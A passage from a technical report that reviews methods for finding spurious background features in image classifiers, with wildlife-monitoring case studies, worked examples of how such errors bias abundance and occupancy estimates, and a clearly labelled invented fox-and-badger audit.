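CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the CFKD paper, so this is not independent confirmation. CFKD's scores are identical for the five datasets that appear in both papers, which suggests that they come from the same runs. But the uncorrected follicle classifier scores 65.9% in one paper and 72.5% in the other, so the size of CFKD's improvement over it is uncertain. The new evidence comes from the four asymmetric datasets, and CFKD failed on one of them.

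On the asymmetric tumour data, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated images looked plausible. Some showed altered cells and others a different colour cast, but Delzer and Bender lacked the expert knowledge of tissue to tell whether the images were right. Anyone using such images to look for spurious features would have the same difficulty.

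The other methods need labels showing which images contain the spurious feature. When Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters saliency maps, they succeeded for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In the symmetric smiling data, SpRAy identified 30 unsmiling portraits as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them had one. With labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC reached 68.8% on follicles, lower than the uncorrected classifier's score.

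Some of SpRAy's apparent mistakes may have been correct detections of spurious features. In the tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that appeared only in the healthy class. The researchers had not planted the bar and had no labels for it, so they did not test whether the classifier relied on it.

CFKD avoids these labels but needs a reliable teacher. In this study, the teacher was a classifier trained on data with equal-sized groups, and building such a dataset requires knowing the spurious feature. An expert could replace the classifier, but the program made four counterfactuals for each image, so the expert would have to judge 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000 images.

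### Successful repair as evidence of detection

A successful repair is some evidence that the counterfactuals showed what the classifier relied on. If the classifier ignored the background, adding foxes on new backgrounds should barely improve its accuracy on unusual combinations. In the squares task, accuracy rose from about the level of guessing to 94.5%, while generic variations of the same pictures had little effect. This is hard to explain unless many of the counterfactuals changed the background that had misled the classifier.

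But the evidence is indirect, because a repair can succeed for other reasons. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD also helped when there was no planted correlation. They suggest that the teacher was correcting the classifier's reliance on other, unknown features. The teacher also gives the classifier general information about the task, though, and accuracy alone can't show how much each effect contributed.

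A failed repair also does not prove that the counterfactuals were wrong. Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer, which may not be enough even when the images show the right feature. And since a repair uses thousands of images, its success is little evidence that any particular one can be trusted. A more direct test would be to plant a feature, show people the counterfactuals and ask them to name it, as researchers have done with saliency maps.

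### Faster methods and entangled changes

SCE takes about 50 seconds to make one counterfactual on the squares task, so making 4,000 would take more than two days on the graphics processor used in the tests. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) presents DiDAE, a method that makes about 48 per second and would make 4,000 in under two minutes.

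DiDAE avoids the step-by-step search. An encoder such as CLIP turns the photograph into a list of numbers *z*. A dictionary supplies directions v<sub>k</sub> in the space of such lists, ideally one for each feature, and c<sub>k</sub> measures how much of feature *k* the photograph has. The program changes one of these amounts to c′<sub>k</sub>, the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images:

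$$z'=z+(c'_k-c_k)\,v_k$$

A diffusion model then turns z′ back into a picture, using a separate code for details that the encoder does not record.

The dictionary is meant to prevent entangled changes, in which several features change at once. Older fast methods use a single direction for the whole classifier. If most blond people in the training portraits are women, that direction can mix hair colour, make-up and gender. Editing a portrait along that direction then turns a blonde woman into a dark-haired man, and nobody can tell which change altered the prediction.

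Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% each method helped CFKD close. For squares, this was 0% for a single-direction method, 77% for DiDAE and 91% for SCE, so the extra speed comes with a smaller improvement. Results for older methods vary surprisingly between papers. DiME closed 69% of the gap here, but 0% in an earlier paper on DiDAE, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), and it did not help with squares in the 2025 CFKD paper either. Small differences between these methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

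Bender and Morik also checked for adversarial examples. They trained a second classifier to imitate the first and counted an edit as valid only if it changed both predictions, since noise that exploits one network's weights should not affect another. For hair colour, 92% of SCE's edits were valid, compared with 42% of DiDAE's and at most 26.5% for the three older programs in the CFKD comparison. This test filters out noise, but the second classifier may also learn the first one's reliance on gender, so a valid edit can still be a false counterfactual.

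DiDAE can also search a whole dictionary for features that a classifier uses. In one test, Bender, Kunz and colleagues used an existing dictionary of 6,144 directions to examine a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars. A direction gained a point whenever a decoded picture changed the real classifier's prediction and, according to the encoder, the intended feature had moved the right way. The resulting list included features of the cars themselves, but also graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found, and rail tracks, which they had not. Changing the tracks altered the prediction in 40 pictures. The pictures also showed that the automatic label for this direction, "tracks", was imprecise, because the feature was a central view down a receding track.

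This is a promising way to find features that nobody suspected, but the practical effect was small. Repairing the classifier with the track pictures raised average accuracy over the combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. The paper's first author judged which directions were spurious.

### The classifier's correlations or the generator's

A generated picture can mislead because the generator has learned its own correlations. Suppose a classifier uses only the coat, but the diffusion model's training images almost always show badgers on grass. As the search turns a fox into a badger, the diffusion model may also turn the snow into grass, because that makes a more typical picture. A person could then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background. The penalty for moving away from the original discourages such changes but can't rule them out. In Delzer and Bender's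 study, the diffusion model learned from the same biased images as the classifier.

A helper classifier adds another source of error. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) evaluated such methods and included a network with random weights, which can't have learned any features. The method still behaved as if that network gave it meaningful guidance, which the paper attributes to the robust classifier used in the cone projection. Someone viewing those images would be learning about the helper classifier instead of the network. SCE and DiDAE don't use such a helper, but DiDAE can change only what its encoder and dictionary represent. Its check also confirms only that the intended feature changed, not that everything else stayed the same.

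There is some evidence that the classifier does shape the counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues show counterfactuals of the same images before and after the classifier was repaired with CFKD. Before the repair, the follicles changed size and the portraits gained or lost a watermark. Afterwards, the cells inside the follicles and the people's expressions changed instead. Since the repair changed the classifier, the generator's own biases can't easily explain the difference. But these are a few selected examples. A stronger test would generate counterfactuals for many classifiers that rely on a planted feature and many that don't, then compare how often the feature changes in the two groups.

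For a single classifier, a simpler check is to test the changes separately. If a counterfactual replaces a fox on snow with a badger on grass, a researcher can paste the original fox onto the grass and run that image through the classifier. If the output is still "fox", changing the background was not enough to alter the prediction, though a drop in the "fox" score may still indicate some reliance on the background.

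## Wildlife monitoring: which parts of the image the models use

The five studies described here applied some of these methods to the models that ecologists use to sort photographs. Three examined classifiers and two examined detectors. A classifier can get a label right from the background alone, but training penalises a detector for drawing its box in the wrong place. Finding that a detector uses the animal is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would.

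### Palms and porcupines

In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) trained a VGG-16 on 111,467 camera-trap photographs of the 20 most common species in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. It was 87.5% accurate on test photographs, with accuracy by species ranging from 95.2% for civets to 54.3% for reedbuck. They split the photographs at random, so these figures don't show how well the classifier would do at new cameras.

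Guided Grad-CAM maps were made to see what the classifier used in single photographs. Each one multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The maps highlighted the faces and tails of baboons. For impala, they highlighted the black streaks on the rump. They also highlighted some dark spots between the hind legs and the belly, which people trained to identify impala had not listed among their usual cues.

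The researchers compared the highlighted features with the ones people use by means of the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the set of features in the maps and *B* the set that people use, it is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If each set has five features and they share four, the coefficient is 0.8. The average over the 20 species was 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Miao and colleagues rightly call this a relatively informal comparison. Four of the authors scored nine photographs per species, 180 in all, and counted a match if at least two of them agreed. The Guided Backpropagation maps are also a doubtful basis for the comparison, because they hardly change when the upper layers of a network are randomised. They may show crisp stripes on a nyala simply because the photograph contains stripes.

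The study's analysis of internal features is more useful. For each species, the researchers found the five late units most informative about that species, then looked at the nine image patches that activated each unit most strongly. For "porcupine", the first unit responded to palm plants, which appeared in most of the porcupine training photographs, and the second responded to quills. For "reedbuck", one unit's patches nearly all showed the same piece of background, because a single camera had taken many of the reedbuck photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs also had a palm feature for porcupines.

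Palms are therefore a good candidate for a spurious feature, but the analysis doesn't prove that the classifier relied on them. A unit that responds to palms would be informative about porcupines even if the later layers gave it no weight, and nobody removed the palms to test whether the classifier used them.

### Does the animal's presence change the output?

*An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in Texas that needed a classifier to separate photographs with animals from empty ones. All the project's cameras pointed at artificial water fountains. Networks trained on photographs from other projects labelled nearly every empty picture "animal". The researchers suspected the fountain, so they removed it from empty pictures by in-filling, and the networks began to label such pictures correctly.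 This is one of the few cases in wildlife work where someone edited a background object and saw the output change, although the paper doesn't report how many labels changed or include a control edit.

They then trained their own classifier and tested it in two experiments. In the first, they paired each of 1,190 daytime photographs that the classifier had correctly labelled "animal" with a "twin", an empty photograph from the same site with similar light and shadows. The classifier labelled 1,133 of the twins (95%) as empty. In the second, they pasted each of three bird pictures into 1,702 empty photographs, at places where animals often stood. This changed the label to "animal" in 5,070 of 5,106 cases (99%).

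The statistical reasoning is weaker than these counts. Moallem and colleagues made "the classifier bases its decision on the animal" their null hypothesis, expressed it as a 95% success rate, and took the failure to reject it as strong support. But a test can fail to reject a hypothesis because it has too little data. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the twins, about 94% to 96%, is more informative. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary empty test photographs was already 96%, so the twin experiment's main new finding is that the light and shadows at the time were not enough to produce the label "animal". At least two-thirds of the 1,190 animal photographs came from the training set, which makes the result even less convincing.

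The pasted birds are better evidence because each edit changed one small area. The output depended on something in that area, possibly the cut edges as well as the bird. Pasting in a rock or a piece of gravel of the same size would have been a useful control.

A classifier could score perfectly in both experiments and still use the background. When the researchers trained a classifier in the same way on photographs from 2017 and tested it on photographs from 2019, it correctly labelled only 77.7% of the empty daytime pictures, almost 20 points lower than before. Plants had grown, and rocks and other objects had moved. At night, when the infrared flash washes out most of the background, accuracy on empty pictures hardly changed. Both the presence of an animal and the background evidently had a large effect on the output.

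### Saliency inside insect boxes

Ordinary camera traps react to body heat, so they often miss insects. In *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring*, Gardiner, Rowlands and Simmons (2024) trained eight very small classifiers that could run on a cheap chip and save only pictures containing insects. The classifiers differed in size, image resolution and whether they received colour or greyscale pictures.

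The researchers computed plain gradient maps, kept only the positive gradients, and scaled each map to run from 0 to 1. They then measured how many of the salient pixels lay inside the boxes that people had drawn around the insects. For a threshold *t* and *N* images, their score is

$$\bar P_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{pixels in the boxes of image }k\text{ with saliency}\ge t}{\text{all pixels of image }k\text{ with saliency}\ge t}$$

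As *t* approaches 1, only the most salient pixels count. The colour classifiers scored higher than the greyscale ones, and their most salient pixels were consistently on insects. Gardiner and colleagues conclude that the colour classifiers relied little on spurious background features.

A score of this kind needs to be compared with the share of the picture that the boxes fill, which may be large because many of the test pictures came from iNaturalist, where people often photograph insects close up. Insects also tend to stand out from their surroundings, and the watermark experiments showed that maps can highlight whatever stands out. These maps would also make it hard to see whether the classifier relied on how the photographs were taken. Most of the insect pictures came from photographs of insects, while most of the "empty" pictures came from photographs of plants, so any difference in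 how people photograph the two, such as a more blurred background, could help the classifier.

Results on field photographs are a better check. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.87 on one collection that the researchers had not used in training, and 0.59 to 0.69 on another. Greyscale classifiers did better than their colour counterparts in six of the eight comparisons. This agrees with the maps, but colour also carries information about the insects themselves.

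### Seals, black ice and rocks

Two studies led by researchers at Duke University examined detectors that find harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) used a collection of 1,974 images to train and test a Faster R-CNN, a common type of detector. The 76 test images contained 132 labelled boxes. The table shows how much of the high saliency fell inside the boxes and how often a box contained the most salient point.

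| Method | Share of high saliency inside the boxes | Boxes containing the most salient point |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 125 of 132 |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 92 of 132 |
| LIME | 48.8% | 122 of 132 |

LayerCAM and HiResCAM are variants of Grad-CAM that give sharper maps. All three rows describe the same detector and the same photographs, so the 19-point difference between LayerCAM and LIME comes entirely from the choice of method. None of these percentages can be read as a measure of how much the detector uses the seal.

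Zhou and colleagues then altered the seals. Covering them suppressed the detection in 97% of the 75 images, replacing them with noise in 80%, and blurring them in 21%. The researchers conclude that the detector relies on the outline of the body and not on contextual shortcuts. Reliance on the outline is plausible, since blurring leaves it mostly intact. But these tests don't rule out contextual shortcuts, because the researchers never changed the ice. A detector that needed both a seal and ice around it would also lose the detection when someone covered the seal.

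Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, did change the surroundings. They used another detector, YOLOv9, and 44 test images in which it had found at least one seal with reasonable confidence. A segmentation program outlined the seals, and a diffusion model generated the new content.

| Edit | Detection lost |
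|---|---|
| Seals replaced with ice or water | 36 of 44 (82%) |
| Seals replaced with boats | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Seals pasted onto 15 other backgrounds | 42 of 660 (6.4%) |

With 44 images, the 95% interval for the first rate is about 68% to 90%. The reported average confidence for the eight images in which a detection survived is 0.108, but that seems to be an average over all 44 images. If so, the surviving detections averaged about 0.59. In those eight images, the detector may have found something seal-like in the filled area, or the outline may have missed part of a seal.

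The boat test worked less well than the table suggests. In 24 of the 44 images, the diffusion model removed the seal without adding a boat. It produced a plausible boat in the other 20, and the detector labelled ten of those boats as seals. Twenty boats are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but the result casts doubt on the claim that the detector had learned the fine detail of a seal's body.

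The background test is the only one that directly measures reliance on context, and its low average miss rate is encouraging. But many of the 15 backgrounds were places like offices and cities, where a seal stands out. Beaches, rocks and winter scenes accounted for about 29 of the 42 lost detections. The detector missed the seals in 32% of the beach images, 18% of the rock images and 16% of the winter images, compared with about 2.5% of the images with the other 12 backgrounds. For a survey in Glacier Bay, the rates for rocks and winter scenes matter much more than the average.

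The false detections in *On Thin Ice* included several patches of black ice, four dark shapes at the edges of images and one dark shape in open water. Saliency maps for a typical case were bright on the ice patch itself. Zhou and colleagues also name rocks mixed with ice as a likely source of mistakes.

Mistaking black ice for seals is not reliance on a spurious feature under the definitions used here, because a dark, curved outline is part of what a seal looks like from above. The detector's error is to label objects as seals with too little evidence beyond that outline. A detector with this problem needs more labelled pictures of black ice without seals, whereas training with seals on varied backgrounds would help a detector that relied on ice.

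### How small the samples were

| Study | Model | Images examined |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Classifier, 20 species | 180 compared with people's cues, 6,000 used to rank units |
| Moallem and colleagues | Classifier, animal or empty | 1,190 twins and 1,702 pictures with pasted birds |
| Gardiner and colleagues | Eight classifiers, insect or none | Test set with 22,162 insect pictures |
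| Zhou and colleagues | Seal detector | 76 |
| Aghakishiyeva and colleagues | Seal detector | 44, some edited many times |

The two seal studies share a study site and most of their authors, so they don't confirm each other independently. Only the Gorongosa study examined a classifier that names species, the closest case to the foxes and badgers, and it didn't edit any images. The 1,702 empty pictures in Texas came from three sites. Many photographs from a few sites can show precisely how a model behaves there, but not whether it behaves the same way elsewhere.

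### The 2026 review's advice

*Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) matches methods to the questions ecologists ask. The table lists some of its advice for classifiers alongside results from earlier in this report.

| Question | Recommended method | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model choose this species? | Grad-CAM and its relatives | Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights did, but revealed only one of four networks trained with printed numbers |
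| Why is this prediction borderline or wrong? | LIME | Helped students notice snow behind wolves, in a study without a reliable classifier for comparison |
| What patterns does the model rely on across the data? | Heatmaps combined over many images | The saliency on traffic signs often depended more on the network or map method than on the training backgrounds |
| When does classification fail? | Edited images and counterfactuals | Flip rates mostly separated classifiers that relied on a second object from those that did not |

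An ecologist would ask the first question to find out whether a classifier uses the animal or its surroundings, but the recommended method is among those with the weakest record of answering it. Edited images give the most direct answer, although the review lists them under robustness. Its advice on choosing between Grad-CAM and related methods is mainly about the size of the animal and the detail in the picture. A sharper map can show more exactly which part of a fox is highlighted, but its sharpness is not evidence that the classifier uses that part.

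Bent and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which looks reasonable to an expert, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model used. They recommend checking maps with edits and with tests like the random-weight test. They are less careful in their examples, where they suggest that a map that is bright on a correctly detected seal can build trust in the model, even though such a map is only plausible until someone tests it. The seal examples come from the Duke project, which shares several authors with this paper, so they are not new evidence for the methods.

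A second example is a program that outlines whales in drone images. LIME gave some importance to disturbed water beside one whale. If the program relies on disturbed water, it could miss whales that lie still, and a survey would underestimate how much time whales spend resting. Smoothing the water in a few hundred images would test whether the program relies on it, but the review shows only individual examples.

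Its most useful recommendation may be to break results down by conditions such as camera, season, habitat and snow cover, because an average can hide large differences between them. For the seals, the rates on beaches and rocks were much higher than the average over all 15 backgrounds.

### How background-driven errors distort a survey

Ecologists often use classifier labels to estimate abundance (the number of animals) or occupancy (the share of sites a species uses). For both estimates, the pattern of classification errors can matter more than their number.

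Suppose cameras take 100 photographs of foxes and 100 of badgers in a snowy area, and the same in a grassy area. Two classifiers each label 90% of the photographs correctly. The first mislabels a random 10% of each species in each area. The second labels 20% of the badgers on snow as foxes and 20% of the foxes on grass as badgers, and makes no other mistakes.

| | "Fox" labels on snow | "Fox" labels on grass |
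|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100 | 100 |
| Random errors | About 100 | About 100 |
| Errors tied to the background | About 120 | About 80 |

With the first classifier, each count typically varies by about four. Taking 100 times as many photographs would shrink this variation from 4% of the count to 0.4%. With the second classifier, foxes would still seem 50% more common on snow, and the extra photographs would only make an ecologist more confident of a difference that doesn't exist.

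Random errors cancel out here because the two species are equally common. If there were 10 foxes and 190 badgers, the same error rate would give about 28 "fox" labels, nearly three times the true number. Random errors can therefore bias estimates for rare species, but they don't create a difference between two habitats with the same mix of animals.

Occupancy is more sensitive to false records, because one is enough to make an empty site look occupied. Let ψ be the true occupancy, *p* the probability that a visit to an occupied site produces a "fox" label, *q* the probability that a visit to an unoccupied site produces one by mistake, and *J* the number of visits. The expected share of sites with at least one "fox" label is

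$$\psi\big[1-(1-p)^J\big]+(1-\psi)\big[1-(1-q)^J\big]$$

Suppose foxes use 40% of sites in both habitats and *p* is 0.5. Random errors give a *q* of 0.05 in both habitats, while errors tied to snow give a *q* of 0.1 on snow and 0 on grass.

| | Snowy sites with a "fox" label | Grassy sites with a "fox" label |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 5 visits | 52% | 52% |
| Errors tied to snow, 5 visits | 63% | 39% |
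| Random errors, 20 visits | 78% | 78% |
| Errors tied to snow, 20 visits | 93% | 40% |

A standard occupancy model corrects for missed animals but assumes that every record is real, so its estimate can't be lower than these percentages. Extra visits worsen the bias in both cases. Only the errors tied to snow also produce a false preference for snow. This example leaves out missed foxes on grass, which could strengthen that false preference.

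Some occupancy models allow for false records, but true presence can be hard to separate from error using survey data alone. *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models* (Monchy, 2025) addresses this problem by adding prior information. But a model that used one false-record rate of 0.05 for all sites would correct the snowy sites too little and the grassy sites too much. It would need a separate rate for each habitat, and the people fitting it would have to know that the background affected the rate.

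Discarding low-confidence labels does not always remove errors caused by the background. If snow raises the "fox" score, the model may label a badger on snow "fox" with high confidence.

### Effects in real surveys

In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) compared ecological results from expert labels with results from a classifier's labels. They used 82,300 labelled images from Kenya and 40,308 from Nepal, and deliberately made some classifiers worse by adding wrong training labels or removing training images.

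The number of species recorded at each camera stayed close to the experts' count when up to 10% of the labels were wrong or only half the training images were used. Patterns of activity over the day were also fairly accurate. But estimates of how people and land management affected where rare species lived were often wrong. In Nepal, expert labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope with only 185 training images, used more sites outside the national park than inside it. None of the classifiers reproduced this result.

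In Kenya, expert labels gave no clear evidence that Grant's gazelle responded to nearby buildings and farms, but labels from many of the classifiers suggested that it used more sites close to them. Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar and had ten times as many training images, did show that pattern. Bevan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers confused the two species. If so, the false records of Grant's gazelle came from places where Thomson's gazelle lived, so the errors were tied to habitat even if the classifiers used only the animals' bodies.

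The study is also limited in what it can show about spurious features, because the researchers trained the classifiers on crops around the animals, which removed most of the background, and tested them on later photographs from the same cameras, which left out new places. However, they found that a classifier's overall error rate poorly predicted errors in the occupancy results. When the training data had wrong labels, the two were not correlated.

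In *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (2025), Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues compared two AI classifiers with volunteers on 51,588 expert-labelled images, with classes including red fox and European badger. The classifiers found a larger share of the badgers than the volunteers did, but generally led to more biased occupancy estimates than the volunteers' labels. The size and direction of the bias varied by location, especially for rarer species. Errors tied to the background would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the mix of species or in the number of photographs taken at night, when both methods did worse.

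They also simulated surveys with different error rates. Precision, the share of "fox" labels that are correct, was the strongest predictor of accurate occupancy estimates. When precision was low, a higher chance of detecting the species made the estimates worse, much as extra visits do in the example above. False "fox" labels are therefore the first concern when mapping occupancy, though missed foxes may matter just as much for counts.

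### An audit of the fox and badger classifier

The following audit and all its numbers are invented. An ecologist wants to compare foxes in snowy and grassy areas using a classifier that does well on photographs from the cameras used to train it.

The researcher starts with saliency maps for a few hundred photographs, and volunteers write down what they see in the bright areas. Their note "snow" is strongly associated with the label "fox", as measured by Cramér's V. This gives her a specific feature to test, but it is not yet evidence that the model relies on snow.

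She then selects 200 photographs of foxes on snow that the classifier labels correctly, taking only one from each burst and using as many cameras as possible. An image editor replaces the snow with grass, and the label changes to "badger" in 60 of them. The flip rate and its approximate 95% interval are

$$0.30\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{200}}=0.30\pm0.064$$

or about 24% to 36%. This edit shows that changing the snowy areas often changes the output, but the editing itself could be responsible.

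As a control, she uses the same program to edit an equal area elsewhere in the same 200 photographs. This changes the label in 8 of them (4%). The difference is 26 percentage points, and its interval is no wider than about 19 to 33 points, regardless of how many photographs change label under both edits. Damage from editing can't easily explain a difference this large, so she has good evidence that the classifier relies on snow.

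She also checks the edited pictures and finds that the program damaged the fox's legs or tail in a tenth of them. By the limits given earlier for faulty edits, the flip rate among the sound edits is between 22% and 33%, so the conclusion stands. The gap between the fox and badger scores also narrowed in most of the 140 photographs whose label did not change.

The edits show how the classifier behaves on altered photographs from cameras used in training. To find out whether the reliance matters for her survey, she needs photographs from new cameras, so she hand-labels 200 of foxes on snow and 200 of foxes on grass.

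| Foxes at new cameras | Labelled "fox" | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| On snow | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| On grass | 130 of 200 | 65% |

This step measures the harm. If foxes were equally common in both areas, her survey would record 46% more of them on snow, even before counting badgers mislabelled as foxes. She needed the edits to attribute the missed foxes to the classifier's reliance on snow, and the new cameras to learn how many foxes the survey would miss. If the classifier had found 186 of the 200 foxes on grass, it would still rely on snow, but that reliance would do little harm at those sites.

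The new photographs are not fully independent, since one fox that lives near a camera may appear in dozens of them. If most of the photographs of foxes on grass came from two cameras, she would need photographs from more cameras before trusting the 65%.

She could retrain the classifier with foxes on varied backgrounds, then repeat the edits and the test with another set of new cameras. If the survey can't wait, she can have volunteers check every "badger" label from the grassy sites, because the missing foxes are among them.
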